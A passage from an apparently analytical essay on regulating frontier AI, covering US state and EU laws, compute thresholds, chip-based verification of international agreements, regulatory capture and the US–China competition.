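| California law | Developers of very large models, with most duties for the richest | A published safety framework, reports on models and incident reports | It relies mainly on disclosure and fines |
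| New York law, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of very large models | Similar disclosures | It also relies mainly on disclosure and fines |
| US–China incident hotline | The two governments | Reporting incidents to each other | No |

Some state laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company wants to add regular risk reports and reviews by an independent evaluator. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier developer could gain by releasing a model a week earlier. Disclosure may still influence investors and employees, and a false statement could bring further legal trouble.

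The European rules are the strongest in the table, but they mainly concern models that reach the European market, so they might never cover a company that used a dangerous model only inside an American laboratory. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight requires designers of high-risk systems to let people understand, override and stop them, and to help those people guard against automation bias. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants and some police tools. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems built only for scientific research, or to most research and testing before a system goes on the market. The article therefore probably doesn't protect the oversight that matters most in Handoff, when AI agents help to build their successors.

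Congress might fill some of these gaps. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that by June 2026 two members had drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act and the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI. Parekh points out in the newsletter *AI* (2026) that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. One of the main disputes is over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should prevent states from making their own. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A weak federal law with broad pre-emption could leave developers under less pressure than they are now.

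Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would remove known developers' incentive to race toward superintelligence, which none of Amodei's five principles does. But enforcing the ban would still require a test that could identify superintelligence before anyone had built it, and inspectors to check that nobody was trying to build it.

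### Stopping a developer outside the agreement

A licensing requirement can stop a careless developer from building a dangerous system only if somebody notices that the developer needs a licence. Large training runs are the easiest to notice because they take thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could require chip makers and cloud companies to ask to see a developer's licence before supplying enough computing power for such a run. These suppliers would have to comply even if the developer never intended to, and there are far fewer of them than possible developers.

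Legal thresholds based on training compute may already be too high to keep capable models under oversight. The EU's stricter duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was about as capable as much larger models from a few months earlier. That puts it below both thresholds, although the European Commission can still apply the stricter duties to a model below the EU's. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 would put that model below California's threshold too.

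Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones, and the threshold would have to keep falling as training became more efficient. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability. Capability thresholds make sense for a company that tests its models honestly, but they work less well for a careless outsider, because regulators can measure capability only after the model exists. They can estimate computing power from chips and electricity before training ends.

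Controlling computing power also does little once a company has published a powerful model's weights, so a rule on open-weight models has to apply before publication. Regulators could require independent tests of a model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them, and allow publication only if the result was acceptable. The main harm would be to defenders such as Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model against OpenAI's agents. Regulators could reduce this harm by giving hospitals and software companies early access to models that weren't yet open to everyone.

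American rules on publication wouldn't stop a company in another country from releasing a model, as Moonshot did in China with Kimi K2.5. Parekh describes a year-long dispute over China and open-source AI between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Amodei supports export controls and three bills intended to restrain China's AI development, including one on chip security. Export controls can leave careless developers in China with fewer chips, but they also affect careful ones and may make the Chinese government less willing to sign an agreement that would bind both.

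### Can countries check on each other?

A treaty could cover developers everywhere if governments could verify each other's compliance. In his September essay, Amodei wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments while taking secret violations seriously. Violations would be hard to detect because they might involve only chips in an ordinary building running a prohibited program.

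A rough calculation shows that a country would have to hide relatively few chips. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is reasonable for a good AI chip from 2023, and that everything goes smoothly.

| Hidden chips | Time to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 | Time to train a model the size of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 days | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 6 months |
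| 100,000 | 2 days | 18 days |

A country with a million AI chips could hide 10,000 by understating its total by 1 per cent. A real project would also need data, experts and many failed experiments, so it would take longer than the chip count alone suggests. Nobody knows how much computing power an AGI would need, but if it needed a very large amount, cheating would be much harder to hide.

Inspectors would have several ways to look for secret projects. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory and check later that they were where their owners claimed. Satellites could look for the cooling equipment and power lines of large data centres. Someone working on the project might also reveal it. If each of these three methods independently had a 50 per cent chance per year of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 87.5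 per cent chance of exposing it in the first year and about 98 per cent within two. But the chances wouldn't be independent if a government knew about all three methods and designed its project to avoid them.

Declared data centres pose the opposite problem, since inspectors may learn too much. If they can see exactly what a chip is computing, they may be able to steal a company's methods or a military secret. Hashes could help here too. A developer could save its model at regular intervals during training and give inspectors only the hash of each version. Inspectors could later pick a short stretch of the training at random and have it repeated on a trusted computer, to check that it produced the next version as claimed. This would show that the declared training had taken place, but it would not rule out undeclared training.

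*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay from the Toda Peace Institute, criticises Amodei's plan for relying too much on democratic countries. It proposes holding talks on verification in the UN General Assembly before the next major leap in AI capability, and giving the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting standards. It also recommends drawing on decades of arms control. During the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases although neither country trusted the other. They had the advantage of counting large objects that were hard to copy.

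Verification doesn't have to be perfect if both sides fear a catastrophe, but inspectors have to find a violation soon enough for the other side to respond. A two-year search may be adequate if a secret project would take five years, but not if it would take 17 days.

Present diplomacy is much less ambitious. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Demis Hassabis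 of Google DeepMind shared the statement and stressed human oversight and safety standards that adapt as AI develops, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026).

The guardrails so far set no limit on training and no penalty for violations. Burnham hopes for an agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027 but acknowledges that the world can't wait until then to act. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

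### Who would gain from the rules?

Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that hurt their competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear, at the expense of start-ups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the AI industry should be trusted to police itself. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and was about to sell shares to the public.

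Whether a rule favours Anthropic depends more on its details than on Amodei's motives. A waiting period that covered only models well beyond the previous best would hold back the leader while others caught up. A waiting period for every model above a fixed level of capability would instead hold back the other companies if the leader had already passed that level before the law took effect. Competitors, independent researchers and the public should therefore see a rule's details before it becomes law, and the companies that proposed it shouldn't choose the auditors.

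A fixed compliance cost burdens small developers more than large ones. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Most proposals deal with this by exempting small companies. But the careless developer could be a small company, particularly one that modifies a powerful open-weight model. Exempting weak models instead would be safer, and a government could pay for testing when a small company's model is powerful enough to need it.

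Foreign competition is a harder problem. If an American law delayed progress by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, and Chinese developers who were 6 to 12 months behind continued at full speed, the delay would erase 35 to 69 per cent of the American lead. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that export controls can protect it. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies slowed down.

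In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible lead. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a year or two is enough, a national slowdown might work, but if it takes ten years, no country could do it alone.

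Rules strong enough to stop a careless developer would also give whoever enforces them a lot of power. Altman and Brockman value competition partly because it helps prevent anyone from gaining that much power. A government that decides who may buy chips could favour its political allies, or forbid private companies to build systems that its own army was building. Legislators could reduce this danger by having separate agencies test models and grant licences, letting companies appeal to the courts, and applying the same limits to the government's own projects. Governments may resist the last measure most, because they would have to let independent inspectors into military laboratories.
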